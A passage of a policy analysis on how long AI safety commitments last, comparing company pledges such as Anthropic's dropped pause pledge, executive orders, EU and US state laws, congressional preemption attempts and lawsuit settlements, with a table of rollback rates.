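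The non-binding Roadmap has produced at least one result. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its biological and chemical weapons filters. The target was for the system to match or beat all the participants in Anthropic's public reward programme combined. Anthropic judged for itself whether it had met the target.

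In November Anthropic paused the release of new frontier models, though it hadn't pledged to do so. Amodei disclosed that the company had held the models back because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough, and that it had limited its own employees' use of one model, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. He said the company could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported the same decision for CNN.

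Anthropic is not known to have stopped a release because of the pledge during the 29 months it was in force, but has restricted two releases at its own discretion since dropping the pledge. This supports Williams and Freund's view that the pledge mattered less than people thought. However, Anthropic can end a discretionary pause whenever it likes, and outsiders could not accuse it of breaking a promise.

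### Other companies and the clauses about rivals

In the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or eliminated commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause development or deployment, or take other steps, if a model was close to a threshold and its protections weren't ready. In the February 2025 version, it described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that whether Google adopted them might depend on what others did. Anthropic took a similar approach a year later. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI added its exception for cases where rivals are less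 careful and stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. Meta had promised in its original framework, from February 2025, to stop developing any model that reached the "critical" level.

Anthropic's current clauses on competitors are more detailed than OpenAI's or Google's:

- If Anthropic has a significant lead in building a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
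- If every rival with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.
- If one rival adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these requires a delay when Anthropic is level with a careless rival. That is probably the most likely situation, and the one in which Anthropic would lose the most by pausing. Anthropic also admits that it often won't know which situation it is in, because rivals keep much of their security and testing private.

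Clauses like these can raise or lower standards. If three developers each promise to match the others, they may all adopt strong protections, but if one is careless, the clauses allow the other two to weaken theirs. A regulator that set a minimum for all three would remove that problem, and Anthropic recommends something close to this in its policy.

### What survived a change of president

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025. This ended the compulsory reporting scheme, which was still unfinished. In April 2025 Trump's budget office replaced the rules for the government's own AI with a version that still required agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it. The order's compute threshold survives in state law.

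The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week, barely took effect. It capped exports of advanced chips to most countries and required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. Companies were due to start complying with most of it on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule and wouldn't enforce it. Most of the text stayed on the books for another 18 months, which greatly overstates how long the rule lasted in practice.

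The American AI testing institute has had three names in three years. In June 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. MacKenzie, in an advocacy group's response titled *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the change as continuing the institute's core mission. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), after which CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

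The change in the institute's priorities matters more than its changes of name. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute now also has to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, but it keeps its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

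The center's independence is less secure. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that a director was hired and fired within days in April, a successor resigned after a few months, and officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Its claim that the center has stopped publishing its research is too broad, because NIST lists draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks, open for comment until February 2027, and a notice about a Chinese model released in August. The missing research seems to be mainly about American models.

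The voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 have outlasted the Biden order that led to the institute, including the order's compulsory requirements. They have also remained in place through two renamings and several directors, probably because both sides benefited. Developers got free expert testing, and officials got an early look at models with military and intelligence uses.

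### Laws delayed before they began

Legislatures have mostly weakened AI laws before the main duties applied. Colorado passed a law in May 2024 against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026. New York's legislators removed the RAISE Act's ban on unreasonably risky releases before the law took effect.

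The EU's delay affected more people. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates the amendment to 27 July, six days before the first deadline. The EU's main reason was that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. The duties on general-purpose models had begun in August 2025 and stayed in force.

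A law is vulnerable during this waiting period because companies can see what it will cost them, while the people it would protect haven't yet benefited from it.

### Attempts to override state laws

SB 53 could also fall to Congress, through preemption, which means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress has considered this repeatedly since 2025:

- In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation by 215 votes to 214, as part of a budget bill (IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*). The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.
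- In November 2025 Republican leaders tried again, as Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported. Congress passed the annual defence bill without the provision.
- In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act with a three-year preemption clause (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).
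- In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft and would set national rules for frontier models (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).
- In September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

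Readers of the June draft disagreed about whether it would override the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said it wouldn't. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said the wording could cover all three. DLA Piper's reading seems safer, because the clause targeted state rules on AI development, which is mostly what these laws regulate.

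Preemption would leave people better protected if Congress replaced SB 53 with stronger duties. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the June draft included its own duties on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblowers. The draft would also have written CAISI into law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan supported it partly because of what Mythos could do. But Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, objected that the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling", so states couldn't go further if the federal rules proved too weak.

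Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as referred to House committees, with no vote. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which sponsors must reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed. Another attempt is likely, because the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, has said that AI regulation will be a top priority for the new Democratic majority.

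### Changes made under suit

Court orders have lasted fairly well, though some expire. Clearview AI's 2022 settlement still limits the company's sales to private customers, but its five-year ban on sales to the Illinois police ends in May 2027. An agency can also undo its own settlement, as the Federal Trade Commission did when it cancelled its order against the writing tool Rytr after a year.

The main safeguards that companies added during lawsuits without a court order have lasted, but they are only about a year old and the companies are free to reverse them. OpenAI has kept its parental controls, and Character.AI isn't known to have reopened open-ended chat to minors since it settled the Garcia case. Both companies still have reasons to be careful, since OpenAI faces many more suits and any company that removed a child-safety feature would give the next plaintiff an easy argument.

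### Comparing the sources

The table applies the same measure to a selection of well-documented cases:

| Source | Months until first rollback or 5 December 2026 | Rollbacks | Total months | Rollbacks per 100 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic's pause pledge 29 (dropped), its ASL-3 protections 18, OpenAI's biology safeguards 17, Amazon's moratorium on police face recognition 78 | 1 | 142 | 0.7 |
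| Executives | Biden's order 15 (revoked), chip controls on China 38 (loosened), testing agreements 27, China's chatbot rules 40 | 2 | 120 | 1.7 |
| Legislatures | EU duties on general-purpose models 16, SB 53 11, SB 243 11, TAKE IT DOWN removal duty 7 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Courts, settlements and lawsuits | Clearview order 55, Rytr order 12 (cancelled), ChatGPT parental controls 14, Character.AI's limits for minors 12 | 1 | 93 | 1.1 |

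Legislatures had the lowest rollback rate and executives the highest, but there were only four rollbacks in 400 months. If every source had the same rate of one per 100 months, legislatures would still have a 64% chance of having no rollbacks in 45 months. The rates also depend heavily on which cases are included. Without Amazon's moratorium, the companies' rate more than doubles to 1.6 per 100 months. Adding the Illinois biometric law, which lasted almost 16 years before legislators limited its damages, would give legislatures one rollback in 235 months.

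The table also leaves out the delays in Colorado and the EU and the end of the Diffusion Rule, because a measure that never applied has no months in force. Counting them would make legislatures look much less reliable.

The better argument that law outlasts promises is that law is harder to undo. Anthropic's board can approve a new RSP and publish it the day it takes effect. Repealing SB 53 would require both houses of California's legislature and normally the governor's signature, and Congress has so far failed to override it. But Amazon's voluntary moratorium is older than any of the statutes in the table, probably because Amazon loses little by keeping it, and Colorado's legislature postponed a binding law that had never been in force.

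Whether a safeguard lasted seems to depend more on how expensive it was to keep than on its legal form. Anthropic dropped its pledge as its models approached levels at which the pledge might have become very expensive to keep, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties days before they were due to start. A measure that has survived when it was expensive to keep deserves more confidence than an older one that nobody has had a reason to attack. The EU's duties on general-purpose models may soon pass such a test if the Commission fines a developer.

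### Rollbacks that were corrections

Some withdrawals are improvements. A withdrawal is more likely to be one if it followed evidence that the measure was unnecessary or didn't work, and if something else still protects against the original danger.

Anthropic's looser cyber filter on Opus 5 is mostly justified, because the model is worse at exploiting flaws and the stricter filter had been blocking a lot of harmless work. The company's decision in October 2024 to test its models every six months instead of every three is harder to judge. Anthropic said the shorter interval had forced its teams to test more often but less well. That is plausible, but the company had also just missed a deadline by three days.

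The EU's delay is partly justified. Companies can't easily follow rules before the technical standards exist, but the EU could have finished those standards sooner, and job applicants and borrowers will go 16 more months without the protections. Ending compulsory reporting under Biden's order was not justified. Trump objected to the order as a barrier to innovation, but he gave no evidence that the reports were useless and did not replace the reporting requirement.

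The pause pledge is the most disputed case. Anthropic's change to it was a rollback, because the company had no new evidence that the danger was smaller. Its reasons were the disadvantages of being the only company to pause and the difficulty of measuring danger. Anthropic kept its existing protections, explained the change openly and added reports that outsiders can use, but a Risk Report can describe an unacceptable risk without preventing anyone from taking it. The change was still more honest than keeping the pledge and using the exception.
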